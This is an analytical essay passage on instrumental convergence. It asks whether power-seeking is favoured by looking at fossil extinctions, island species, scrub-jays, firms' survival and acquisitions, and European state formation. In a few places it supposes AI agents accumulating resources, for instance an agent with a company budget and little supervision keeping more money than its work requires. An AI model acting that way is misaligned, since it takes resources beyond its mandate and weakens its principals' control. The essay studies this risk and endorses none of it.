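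Bacteria that live inside other organisms have lost even more. *Carsonella*, which lives in the cells of sap-feeding insects, has a genome of only about 160,000 base pairs and cannot live outside its host. Tapeworms have no gut and absorb food that their hosts have already digested. Selection stopped preserving abilities that the host made unnecessary, and in small bacterial populations harmful losses can also spread by chance. These bacteria and tapeworms still need resources, but they survived while losing most of their own means of getting them. People who cite a powerful host as an example rarely mention the dependants that persisted alongside it.

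Many animals also stop gathering food once they have enough. In 1971 the ecologist Thomas Schoener distinguished animals that maximise the energy they collect from those that minimise the time they spend meeting a fixed energy need. Van Valen mentions animals that gather as little food as possible because this reduces their exposure to predators.

Suppose that another hour of feeding would increase an animal's expected number of surviving young by 1% if it survived to breed, but would carry a 2% risk that a predator kills it first. Animals that stopped an hour earlier would leave about 1% more descendants, so selection would favour rest over accumulation even though more food would still be useful.

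An agent that reasoned about its prospects would make the same choice as these animals, so they do not refute instrumental convergence. They also show that an animal can improve its chances of survival if it stops gathering resources. When extra resources bring little benefit and are dangerous to gather, we should not expect either selection or reasoning to lead an agent to take everything it can.

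### Comparing survivors with the extinct

Researchers can use the fossil record to examine whether the lineages that vanished were smaller or used less energy than those that lasted. Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023), in *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, studied 6,562 genera of bottom-dwelling marine animals from 485 million to 1 million years ago. They compared body size with geographic range, the greatest distance between places where each genus occurred.

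A genus can disappear from the fossil record because it died out or because nobody has found its later fossils. Monarrez and colleagues therefore used a method ecologists developed for wild animals. Ecologists mark animals, recapture some of them later, and use the pattern of recaptures to estimate how many of the others are still alive. Applied to fossils, the same calculation separates extinction from poor sampling, although it cannot recover genera that left no fossils.

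In normal times, genera with narrow ranges were much more likely to go extinct in all five classes of animals. Small size clearly raised the risk only in bivalves (such as clams) and gastropods (such as snails), and it did so less than a narrow range. During the five largest mass extinctions, a wide range gave less protection, and it gave none to trilobites or either class of brachiopods. In those extinctions, the risk was greater for larger trilobites and for smaller gastropods, while size had no measurable effect in bivalves or brachiopods.

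The results for range are the best support for accumulation in this comparison, since a widespread genus occupies more of the seabed than a local one. But a genus can be widespread because its larvae drift on ocean currents. It then lives as many separate populations, none of which needs to hold many resources, and its wide range helps it survive mainly because a local disaster cannot reach all of them. This is more like keeping copies in several places than growing powerful in one.

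The effect of size on extinction risk also varies in other groups. *Selectivity of mass extinctions* (Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues, 2023) reports that size generally made no difference to extinction in land mammals until the Pleistocene, when many of the largest died out. Larger fish, lizards and snakes were more likely to die out in the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago. *High extinction risk in large foraminifera during past and future mass extinctions* found that large foraminifera (single-celled organisms with shells) were at greater risk in that extinction and in the one at the end of the Permian. It found no clear effect of size in two other mass extinctions, when foraminifera were smaller on average.

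Evidence about energy use is scarcer, because researchers have to infer energy use from body size, temperature and living relatives. In 2018 Luke Strotz and colleagues estimated the resting metabolic rates of 299 species of bivalves and gastropods from the western Atlantic over roughly the last five million years. The species that died out tended to have higher rates than those that survived. If using more energy simply helped species survive, we would expect nearly the opposite. However, the study covers only one region and two groups of animals.

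Payne and colleagues describe less direct evidence from anatomy. The end-Permian extinction fell most heavily on animals with thick shells and simple systems for breathing and circulating blood. These animals may have been less able to cope with warm, acidic, low-oxygen water. In the end-Cretaceous extinction, the animals thought to be more sensitive to acidity survived better. A body that delivers oxygen well can support an active life, but this ability may have helped animals survive the end-Permian extinction for reasons unrelated to competition.

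Blaire Van Valkenburgh and colleagues reported in 2004 that two major groups of extinct North American dogs evolved larger bodies and came to eat almost nothing but meat. As they did so, their species lasted for shorter periods. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues argued that large size helped individual animals compete but committed them to hunting large prey, which made their species more vulnerable to extinction.

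Geerat Vermeij puts more weight on competition than most biologists. According to UC Davis, his book *Nature: An Economic History* argues that life and human history both move towards larger and more powerful actors, but that these dominant groups are more vulnerable to sudden disruption. If so, the examples of powerful organisms that people cite today depend partly on how recently the last disruption happened. For example, a list made shortly before the end of the Cretaceous would have included *Tyrannosaurus*.

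Larger organisms sometimes survived more often than others and sometimes less often, as did the power-seekers in the invented populations described earlier. The fossil record therefore gives no general figure for how much size or energy use improves survival.

### When competition or danger disappears

Islands often lack the predators and rivals that made a resource-intensive trait worthwhile on the mainland, so they provide a natural test of whether the trait persists when its benefits shrink. Biologists call this weakening of selection pressure "relaxed selection".

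Elephants that reached Mediterranean islands during the Pleistocene had less land to feed on and little need for great size to deter predators, so smaller bodies became an advantage. One species on Sicily evolved to be only about a metre high at the shoulder, while its mainland ancestor was close to four metres. But some small island mammals, including rodents, evolved larger bodies, so removing predators and rivals does not always favour smaller ones.

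Birds show a similar response. In 2016 Natalie Wright, David Steadman and Christopher Witt examined 366 populations of Caribbean and Pacific birds and found smaller flight muscles and longer legs on islands with fewer predators, even among birds that could still fly. Flight muscles help a bird escape, but they take a lot of energy to build and maintain, so birds with smaller ones can do better where there are fewer predators.

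Such changes take many generations, and some dispositions fade very slowly. Tammar wallabies on Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, had lived without mammalian predators for about 9,500 years when Daniel Blumstein and colleagues tested them in 2000. The wallabies became more alert when they saw a stuffed fox or cat, but not when they heard recordings of predators. Like van Fraassen's mouse, they had inherited a response that their ancestors needed, though only part of it remained.

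Selection explains the island cases better than instrumental reasoning does. A bird could not decide to grow smaller flight muscles even if it understood what they were for, and the wallabies stayed wary of animals that had not threatened their ancestors for thousands of generations. In a wild population, a trait can shrink over generations when individuals with less of it leave more descendants, but a model's learned parameters normally stay fixed after training. If training gave a model a habit of gathering resources, the habit might remain after it stopped being useful, until developers noticed it and trained it away.

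### Animals that can plan

Some animals may respond to changed payoffs within their own lifetimes by thinking ahead. This is hard to show, because an animal that stores food for winter may be following an inherited urge without any idea of winter. Squirrels raised alone bury nuts even though they have never experienced a shortage.

In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* designed to separate planning from such urges. They used western scrub-jays, which hide food and recover it later. Each jay alternated between waking up in a compartment where it always got breakfast and one where it never did. In the evenings during this training, the birds could eat powdered pine nuts but had no food they could hide, so they could not learn by trial and error where hiding food would be useful.

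One evening, the experimenters unexpectedly gave the jays whole pine nuts and access to trays in both compartments. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. They had never been able to store food for those mornings before, so past rewards for doing so could not explain the choice.

The jays might have stored food in one compartment because they associated it with hunger. In a second experiment, they therefore got breakfast in both compartments, always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When the jays could store both foods, they tended to put each one where it had been missing. This makes hunger an unlikely explanation, although an inherited tendency to spread different foods evenly between places could produce the same result.

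The experiment is good evidence that jays can take future needs into account when deciding where to store food. It is much weaker evidence that reasoning led them to store food at all, because natural selection had already given them a strong urge to do so. An animal can have an evolved urge to gather resources and still use something like planning to decide how to act on it.

Few of the organisms that people cite as power-seekers have shown that they can represent a future need and choose a new means of meeting it. Trees, ants, newly hatched cuckoos and parasites gather resources or displace rivals, but none has shown this ability. There is evidence of it in great apes and some birds, and humans clearly have it. A planning AI system would resemble these apes, birds and humans more than it resembles a tree, although they all have inherited drives as well.

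## Firms: deliberate strategy or market filtering

The people who run firms can plan, and unlike scrub-jays they leave written records such as minutes, emails and memoirs. But economists have argued since 1950 that an industry can look well planned even if nobody in it has foreseen anything. When a company buys its rivals, most observers assume that its directors expected to gain.

### Travellers who pick a road at random

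In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on it are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If somebody then moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed route.

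An industry can respond to changed payoffs even if none of its firms does. In Alchian's example, wages rise and every employer says he has left his workforce alone. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than the others and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour. To find out whether anyone is reasoning about payoffs, a researcher therefore has to follow individual firms.

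Alchian also borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each of them one player would have been ahead the whole time. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would remain after a thousand years. Alchian concluded that we can't infer anything about a firm's foresight from its having survived a hundred years until we know how many firms started and what risks they took.

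A firm can also survive without being the best possible firm, as long as it makes some profit. To do that, it has to do better than its actual competitors, who may be lazy or ignorant. A bakery that covers its costs can survive without ever opening a second shop.

Alchian left out foresight to see what market filtering could do by itself, though he did not believe that managers act at random. He then added two kinds of deliberate behaviour: trial and error, and copying successful firms. Copying can spread a practice without the reasoning behind it. If a few famous companies bought their rivals and prospered, others might do the same, even though many of their directors had never worked out whether acquisitions are profitable.

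### Whether markets favour firms that maximise profit

The historian of economics Clément Levallois observes in *One analogy can hide another* (2009) that evolutionary and mainstream economists both claim Alchian's article as their own. The mainstream reading resembles an argument Milton Friedman made in 1953. Friedman said that a business might act from habit or by chance, but it would prosper and gain the resources to expand if its actions matched those of a well-informed profit-maximiser, and would lose resources if they did not. He concluded that economists could predict what firms do by treating them as if they maximised profit, whatever their managers were thinking.

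If Friedman is right, firms' seemingly strategic behaviour is weak evidence that they reason instrumentally, just as a cuckoo chick's efficiency is weak evidence that it understands nests.

The economist Edith Penrose had already objected to Alchian's version in 1952. She argued that managers do plan, and that treating their innovations as chance mutations leaves them unexplained. She also asked where competition comes from. Organisms compete because they produce more offspring than their surroundings can feed, but markets become crowded only when people who want to make money start or expand businesses. On this view, market selection depends on the profit motive, which Alchian's account was supposed to make unnecessary. Penrose added that firms can try to change their surroundings as well as adapt to them.

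In *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "a Bad Thing"?* (2011), Levallois reports that Penrose also suspected that biological analogies had a conservative bias, as in social Darwinism. Her analytical objections don't depend on this suspicion, and the one about competition is hard to answer. But even when people plan sincerely, their plans may not explain who succeeds. Alchian pointed out that well-informed people disagree so much about an uncertain future that their actions, taken together, may look no different from random ones.

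In a 1964 essay, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, and in later papers, Sidney Winter asked when Friedman's argument would work. In outline, it requires that the industry already contain firms that act as a maximiser would. Those firms must keep to their methods and use their profits to grow, and conditions must stay the same long enough for their growth to drive out the other firms.

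The condition about growth matters because a less profitable firm can outgrow a more profitable one. Suppose two equally large firms earn 10% and 5% a year. The owners of the more profitable firm spend all its earnings on their families, while the other firm reinvests all its profits. After 30 years the first firm is the same size and the second is 4.3 times as large, with about 81% of their combined business. As with the imaginary charities, selection favoured the one that accumulated, although the other served its owners' goals at least as well.

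Winter also noticed that competition tests a firm's habits only under conditions that have occurred. Two firms may behave identically while oil is cheap, one because its managers calculate what to do and the other out of habit, and then behave differently when the price doubles. To predict what surviving firms will do in new conditions, we need to know how their managers decide.

### Replacing firms or changing them

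Market selection explains most about an industry if its firms differ and are slow to change. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that industries change more through the replacement of organisations than through adaptation within them. Their later explanation was that investors and customers prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions, but the routines that make an organisation reliable also make it rigid. They accepted that managers try to adapt, but thought that managers usually do so too slowly and that the attempt itself can endanger the organisation. In 1993 Terry Amburgey and colleagues reported that Finnish newspapers that made major changes became more likely to close, especially soon afterwards.

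Economists have estimated something close to the two shares by dividing an industry's productivity growth into parts. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that about half of the growth in US manufacturing between 1977 and 1987 came from improvements inside plants that stayed open. About a quarter came from new plants replacing closed ones, and most of the rest from changes in how much business each surviving plant did. In US retailing in the 1990s, however, they found that nearly all the growth came from new shops replacing less productive ones.

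Adaptation therefore mattered a great deal in manufacturing and very little in retailing, but the retail result depends on counting individual shops rather than companies. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains whose managers had planned the expansion, and many of the closed ones were independent. Neither estimate concerns power-seeking directly, but they show that replacement at one level, such as shops, can result from strategy at another, such as chains.

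### The missing firms

Unlike biologists, economists have fairly good records of failures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 34.7% of private-sector establishments born in March 2013 were still operating in 2023. An establishment is usually a single place of business, so a firm can own several. About a fifth of the 2013 group closed in the first year, and fewer closed in most later years. Ten-year survival was lower in mining and oil and gas extraction, at 24.5%, and in the information industry, at 29.1%.

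More recent figures are similar. According to Sherwood News (2025), 51.6% of the US businesses founded in March 2019 were still operating five years later. Of those founded since 1994, about a third lasted ten years, a fifth lasted twenty and 13% lasted thirty. A business that has lasted ten years therefore has about a 60% chance of lasting another ten, nearly twice a new business's chance of lasting its first ten.

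Market filtering alone could produce the same pattern as businesses learning how to survive. Suppose that half of all new businesses are fragile, with a 10% chance of surviving each decade, half are sturdy, with a 60% chance, and none of them ever changes.

| Years since founding | US businesses still operating (approximate) | Invented mixture still operating | Sturdy share of the invented survivors |
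|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 35% | 86% |
| 20 | 20% | 18.5% | 97% |
| 30 | 13% | 11% | over 99% |

The invented mixture matches the real figures quite closely without any learning. Real businesses probably do learn, but a falling failure rate is poor evidence that they do.

Larger companies disappear quickly too. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within roughly ten years of first reporting sales, with estimates ranging from 7 to 12 years depending on the method. A company's risk of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on its age. Companies that were larger when they entered the data tended to last longer, which is some evidence that resources help. But investors may have put more money into companies that already had good prospects.

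At this death rate, a few companies would reach a great age by luck. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if the world had 100 million companies, all facing this risk, about 4,500 would survive a century. Probably none would survive two centuries, so the few companies that have lasted much longer must differ from typical listed companies in some way.

Firms often disappear without failing. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1% of the exits, while bankruptcy caused 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. A founder who sells her company for a fortune may have achieved what she wanted, but the company vanishes from the data while its buyer remains. In a comparison of surviving and vanished firms, each acquisition therefore counts in the buyer's favour, even if the seller gained more from it.

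The missing population also includes businesses that are still open but too small for anyone to cite. In 2011 the economists Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley examined a survey that asked Americans who were starting businesses how large they wanted them to become. About three quarters preferred a size they could manage by themselves or with a few key employees, and about a quarter wanted the business to be as large as possible. This suggests that most founders don't set out to build large companies, though some may have had modest aims because they expected little success. The survey is among the best available evidence on how common ambition is among firms, because it recorded founders' intentions before anyone knew which businesses would succeed.

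Older businesses are also more visible, which adds to the prominence filter. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* reports that in March 2025, the 15% of establishments in Oregon that dated from before March 1993 employed 40% of private-sector workers.

### What markets select for

Even a filter this severe might favour something other than power. Economists long assumed that it favoured efficiency, because studies had found that productive plants were more likely to stay open. But those studies usually measured a plant's output by its revenue, which rises if the plant makes more or charges higher prices.

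Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), separated efficiency from profitability using data on plants' quantities and prices in US industries with fairly uniform products, such as concrete and cardboard boxes. Suppose one plant makes 110 boxes and sells them at $9 each, while another uses the same inputs to make 100 boxes and sells them at $11 each. The first plant is more efficient, but the second makes more profit because it takes in $1,100 instead of $990.

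Foster and colleagues found that efficient plants tended to charge less, so the revenue figures had understated their advantage. Efficiency and strong demand both helped plants survive, but demand mattered more. Markets therefore selected for profitability, which depended only partly on efficiency.

A plant can face strong demand because it has loyal customers, because it is near a building site, or because it has no competitors nearby. Only the last of these is much like power, and that may be due to luck. But a company that deliberately bought out its local rivals would have the same advantage. Market selection can therefore preserve power-seeking without favouring it over good service or a good location.

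### Why bold strategies look good

Managers and business writers mostly learn from firms that still exist. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argued that this makes risky practices look better than they are. A practice unrelated to performance among all firms can seem to improve performance among the survivors. For example, concentrating resources on a single project may look wiser than spreading them across several.

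Survivorship bias can hide the fact that a practice does harm on average. In an invented example, 1,000 cautious firms each earn 5% a year and survive. Another 1,000 borrow heavily to buy their rivals. Of these, 300 earn 20%, while 700 lose 10% and close. The firms that buy rivals lose 1% on average, but the survivors among them earn four times as much as the cautious firms. A business magazine's profile of the 300 most profitable firms would include only firms that had bought their rivals.

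Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, describes how Denrell got the idea for his research. Denrell was listening to a talk about people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders persisted after early failures and could win support for projects that others doubted. Denrell reflected that spectacular failure requires the same qualities, because it takes persistence and charm to lose a great deal of other people's money on a bad idea.

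Even the longest records of success can reflect luck more than skill. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed in a simple model that the average skill of survivors may rise at first and later fall when luck lasts from one period to the next and is occasionally enormous. The firms that outlast nearly all others are then mostly those with extreme luck.

A firm's results also affect what people say about its motives. Rosenzweig (2007) discusses commentators who called the computer maker Dell "complacent" after its performance slowed, although its managers had known since the late 1990s that its dominance would not last and had moved into storage, printers and televisions. If Dell's sales had risen, the same commentators might have praised its ambition. Business journalism is therefore poor evidence of why firms act as they do.

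In 2013 Alex Coad and colleagues avoided some of these errors by following more than 6,000 British start-ups, including those that failed. Growth from year to year was close to random, but businesses that had grown were more likely to survive. We would expect the same of gamblers, because those who win early can afford a later run of losses. Resources helped these businesses survive, but those with the most had often not gained them through special skill or effort.

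The evidence on acquisitions is less favourable. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz measured how share prices reacted when US companies announced purchases, a method that keeps later failures in the sample. They estimated that between 1998 and 2001 the buyers' shareholders lost about 12 cents for every dollar spent, mostly through a small number of very large deals. In 2018 Ulrike Malmendier, Enrico Moretti and Florian Peters compared companies that won close bidding contests with the rivals that lost. The two groups' share returns had been similar beforehand, but over the next three years the winners did 24% worse.

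Both bidders in these contests wanted to buy the same company, and the one that lost went on to earn higher returns for its shareholders. The comparison doesn't measure which companies lasted longer, so it doesn't rule out that buying rivals helps a company survive. But it undermines the claim that companies make acquisitions because acquisitions benefit their owners.

### When discipline weakens

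In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen proposed that many acquisitions serve managers rather than shareholders. He defined free cash flow as the money left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would do best if managers paid this money out, but managers gain power and often higher pay from running a larger company. Jensen therefore expected managers to expand too far when they had spare cash and little pressure from lenders or possible buyers of the company. His main example was the US oil industry. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, oil companies kept exploring when the expected returns no longer justified it, and some bought businesses they knew little about, including a department-store chain.

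Cash windfalls can test whether managers expand only because expansion benefits the company. If they do, spare cash should not lead them to expand when the company has no better opportunities than before. In 1994 Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer examined eleven US companies that had received large payments from lawsuits, which left their business prospects unchanged. Managers mostly kept the money in the company, and often spent it on acquisitions and other investments that did badly. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that the managers were trying to keep their companies alive and independent, with themselves in charge. That is a fairly pure form of power-seeking, though eleven companies are a small sample.

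During the 1980s, many US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers from losing their jobs to a new owner. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2003 that the affected companies paid their workers more, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, while productivity and profits fell. They concluded that the typical manager preferred a quiet life to expanding the company. In 2016, Todd Gormley and David Matsa found that protected managers did make some acquisitions that reduced their companies' value, but chose ones that lowered the risk of financial trouble.

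These results fit Jensen's idea that managers pursue their own interests at shareholders' expense, but they count against the idea that those interests always favour growth. Many managers seem to have wanted security more than size. Managers in existing companies also responded within a few years, much faster than market selection could replace one kind of company with another. This is good evidence that they were acting on their own judgment of what they could get away with.

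A few documents show such reasoning directly. In February 2012 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote to his finance chief about buying small rivals such as Instagram. The finance chief asked whether the purpose was to neutralise a potential competitor, hire talented people or improve Facebook's product. Zuckerberg replied that it was a combination of neutralising a competitor and improving the product. Within an hour he wrote again to say he had not meant to suggest buying companies to stop them competing. Facebook bought Instagram that April, and a committee of the US House of Representatives published the emails in 2020. They show Zuckerberg choosing power as a means before the results were known. However, they come from one of the world's most prominent companies, so they cannot show how common such reasoning is.

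### Firms are not independent of people

Firms consist of people, so their power-seeking may just be human power-seeking. This would weaken the argument that very different things all seek power. If a firm's behaviour follows entirely from the ambitions of the people in it, then observing firms, however many, adds no evidence for someone who already knows how ambitious people are.

Firms probably add something to human motives, because an organisation can lead people with ordinary motives to act much more acquisitively than they would at home. A manager with no taste for power may buy a rival because her bonus depends on sales, and a board may promote whoever expands a division fastest. But Hurst and Pugsley's modest founders and Bertrand and Mullainathan's contented managers show that firms don't always have this effect.

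The evidence from firms that bears most directly on AI is about managers, because they are capable planners entrusted with other people's resources. A company might put an AI agent in a similar position by giving it a budget, access to the company's accounts and little supervision. The agent would then have some of the same opportunities to keep more money than its work required. But the managers in these studies already wanted to keep their jobs and enjoy their standing, and training might not give an AI agent similar desires.

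## States: expansion, survival and the states that disappeared

Scholars of international relations disagree about states much as economists disagree about firms. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that competition and imitation produce states that guard their power, whatever their leaders intend. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argued that states expand because their leaders reason about how to survive. Both belong to the realist school, which explains world politics mainly by competition for power and security.

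### Filtered states and calculating states

Waltz assumes that states want to survive and that no authority stands above them, a condition the field calls anarchy. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces the rest of the theory to Alchian and other economists of his time. One of them, Stephen Enke, remarked that nobody admires the intellect of the houseflies that end up in a warm house on a cold night, since equally clever flies are dying outside. Waltz likewise did not need to assume that any leader was rational. He expected states with prudent policies to rise, careless ones to decline, and the rest to imitate the successful ones.

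Waltz treats power as a means, and thinks a state can have too much of it. His essay *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* describes how a weak state can invite attack, while a very strong one can frighten others into arming and joining forces against it, which realists call balancing. According to Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), Waltz thinks a sensible state will try to be somewhat stronger than its likely rivals but will not try to dominate them.

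Mearsheimer's theory has five premises: states exist in anarchy, every great power can harm the others, no state can be sure what another intends, survival is every state's main goal, and great powers are rational. He concludes that a great power is safest when it dominates its region, so it should take opportunities to gain power whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The argument depends on uncertainty about intentions, because a friendly neighbour may have a hostile government in ten years.

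Waltz and Mearsheimer make different predictions about states that did not seek power. Waltz expects many such states to have existed and to have done badly. If he is right, states that vanished or declined should have neglected their power, or grabbed too much of it, more often than states that lasted. Mearsheimer expects few great powers ever to have neglected their power, since the same reasoning leads all of them to the same conclusion. If he is right, states that failed should have sought power about as much as those that survived, but had worse luck, worse geography or fewer resources.

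Mearsheimer objects that Waltz cannot predict what happens among great powers without predicting what great powers do. He also points out that if reckless states are common, prudent ones have to arm more heavily than Waltz supposes. Rendall thinks both theorists wrongly assume that great powers seek security, and calls it "preposterous" to treat Hitler's foreign policy as a rational attempt to make Germany safer.

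Mearsheimer's argument is easier to apply to AI than Waltz's because it does not need a history of selection. But its premises may not hold for AI. A company's AI agent is not in anarchy, because it works under people who can inspect it, restrict it and settle its conflicts with other agents. Survival may also not be among its goals. Agents that rival armies sent against each other would be closer to the situation Mearsheimer describes.

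### How Europe's states became fewer

Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, summed up his theory of European history in the phrase "War made the state, and the state made war." As armies and weapons became more expensive, rulers had to collect more taxes and recruit more men, and they built administrations to do it. Larger states could better afford this, so they conquered smaller ones and used the new land to pay for the next war. The rulers wanted to win their wars, but Tilly argued that they neither intended nor usually foresaw the national states that resulted.

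*War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) cites Tilly's estimate that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and 25 in 1918. The starting figure depends heavily on what counts as a state. Theopolis Institute's *State-formation* (2011) cites an earlier book of Tilly's for a figure of 500 in 1500, and *Millennium of European state formation*, an essay on his work, gives more than 1,000 for the period around 900 to 1000. On any of these counts, most of Europe's states disappeared. Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* reports that European states with at least one city lasted less than a century on average.

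The political scientist Scott Abramson tested the theory on data that included states that later disappeared. For *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), he mapped the states of Europe between 1100 and 1790, using historical atlases and adding small principalities and city-states that the atlases had left out. He counted a territory as a state if it was free of foreign military occupation, could tax, and had a single executive.

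A few enormous states account for the growth in average state size that seems to confirm Tilly's theory. The average rose from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, while the median fell from about 15,100 in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. Large states were also more likely to disappear. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th.

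Abramson's explanation is that a rich town could hire an army before governments conscripted whole populations, and fifteenth-century Venice had 60% more revenue than France. He says the effects of war that other scholars describe appear only in the few cases they used to build their theories. If he is right, the prominence filter has misled specialists as well as casual observers.

Cederman and colleagues matched Abramson's borders to records of 346 wars between states and reached a conclusion closer to Tilly's. The number of states fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, but the chance that two random places in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 9% to 23%. States that had spent at least a quarter of the period at war were much larger than the rest. Small states were far more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, but the opposite was true in peacetime. States often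 disappeared in peacetime for reasons such as dynastic unions, in which one ruler acquired another's territory by marriage or inheritance.

The two studies are therefore more compatible than they first appear. A kingdom that joined another through marriage counts as a death in the data, although its royal family may have gained power, much as a founder may do well by selling her company. If we exclude such unions, larger states seem more likely to survive. But size is only a rough measure of power-seeking, because a large state may have inherited its land, and Genoa was small but competed fiercely for trade and colonies.

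Tilly's theory also implies that conquest leads to further conquest. When Cederman and colleagues compared pairs of states, past gains in war predicted further gains. But when they compared each state with its own earlier record, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Some states may have been better at war throughout the period, rather than becoming better at it by winning.

### States that have died since 1816

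Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, pointed out that scholars often assumed survival was every state's main goal but had not systematically studied how often or why states died. Knowt's student notes on the article list 50 state deaths between 1816 and 1992, 35 of them violent. The definition of state death includes conquest, long occupation, joining a federation and breaking up.

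Fazal's main finding is that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer state and cannot trust the other's promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to seize it first. Poland, a famous example from the century before her data begin, lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria, which took its territory in stages until nothing was left in 1795.

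Poland also fits Waltz's theory. Its nobles distrusted strong kings, kept the army small and allowed a single deputy to block a whole session of parliament, while its neighbours armed. A single case cannot separate the effect of weakness from that of location. Across her whole sample, Fazal found that buffer states died significantly more often, but that power was only tenuously related to survival.

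It is harder to measure whether balancing protected states. States that feel threatened look for allies, so states with allies could die more often even if alliances helped them, just as people in hospital die more often than people at home. Fazal's later book, *State Death*, concludes that the fate of states has depended largely on political geography and changing norms about conquest. That leaves balancing with a much smaller role than Waltz gives it.

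Fazal's data are far better than a list of great powers for comparing states that survived with states that disappeared, and they give little support to the idea that states survived by accumulating power. One weakness is that the data measure how much power a state had, and a weak state may have been trying hard to become strong.

The other is that her list includes only states with at least 500,000 people and some form of international recognition. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* adds 100 states that earlier lists had missed, for a total of 363. By this count, the number of states fell from 134 in 1816 to a low point in 1912, as states conquered, absorbed or united with one another. European empires conquered many of the missing states in Africa and Asia, so including them might show that weakness was more dangerous than Fazal found.

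### States that expanded too far

In his 2001 book, Mearsheimer counted five modern states that had tried to dominate their regions. Coalitions defeated Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, imperial Japan and Nazi Germany, and only the United States succeeded. He also cited a study of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the side that started the war won 39 times, or about 60%.

A single war of expansion can be a good bet even when a long series is not. A state with a 60% chance of winning each war has only about an 8% chance of winning five in a row. Anyone who studied only states that had won five would see expansion succeed every time.

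Rendall's comparison of Sweden and Prussia shows what such a gambler risks. Sweden was a great power in the seventeenth century, then dropped out of the competition and had three fairly quiet centuries. Prussia kept competing and became the core of a united Germany, which twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up partitioned. The Allies formally abolished Prussia in 1947. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands also stopped competing and survived.

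These cases lead Rendall to distinguish surviving as a state from surviving as a great power, which Waltz had treated as one. Most modern states survive easily, including countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea. Surviving as a great power is hard, and states that behave as if they wanted as much influence as possible are more likely to manage it. Rendall compares great powers to gamblers at the top table of a casino, who all had to bet heavily to get there, although most gamblers would be better off elsewhere.

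Rendall uses this to explain, convincingly, why great powers are so aggressive. But it also means we can learn much less from them about capable agents in general. Sweden's government was quite capable of planning, and it is missing from the usual list of examples because it stopped seeking that kind of power.

The famous collapses are also a selected group. Historians write far more about Napoleon's defeat than about small kingdoms that a neighbour absorbed because they had armed too little. Overexpansion clearly ruined some states, but these cases do not show that it ruined more states than weakness did.

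### After conquest became rare

Fazal found that violent state death almost ceased after 1945. If states had accumulated power only to avoid elimination, we might expect them to stop once elimination became rare.

Some states have given up armies, weapons or territory. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still has none. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them around 1990, as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended. President F. W. de Klerk later cited these changes as reasons, although critics suspected that his government also wanted to keep the weapons from a future black-majority government. European empires gave up most of their colonies. Within Europe, the chance that two random places belonged to the same state peaked at about 37% during the Second World War and fell to 17% after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, according to Cederman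 and colleagues.

Other states kept accumulating power in different forms. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. As a share of economic output, world military spending has fallen from about 6% in the early 1960s to about 2.5%, but total spending in 2024 was the highest the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had ever recorded.

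Both theories can account for this mixture. On Waltz's theory, armies and defence ministries that formed in a more dangerous age may persist long after the danger has passed, just as the wallabies stayed alert to predators that had been absent for thousands of years. On Mearsheimer's theory, leaders keep arming because they cannot be sure the calm will last. They have some reason for this doubt. Fazal attributes the norm against conquest largely to the United States and warns that it could weaken if American power or preferences changed. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a state could still attempt conquest.

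The test also requires that power became less useful, which may not have happened. If nuclear weapons and alliances made conquest rare, states that gave them up could be in danger again, so the rarity of conquest would not show that power is unnecessary. A state that neglects its power today may survive but still lose influence, so only one of the two kinds of selection that Rendall describes has weakened.

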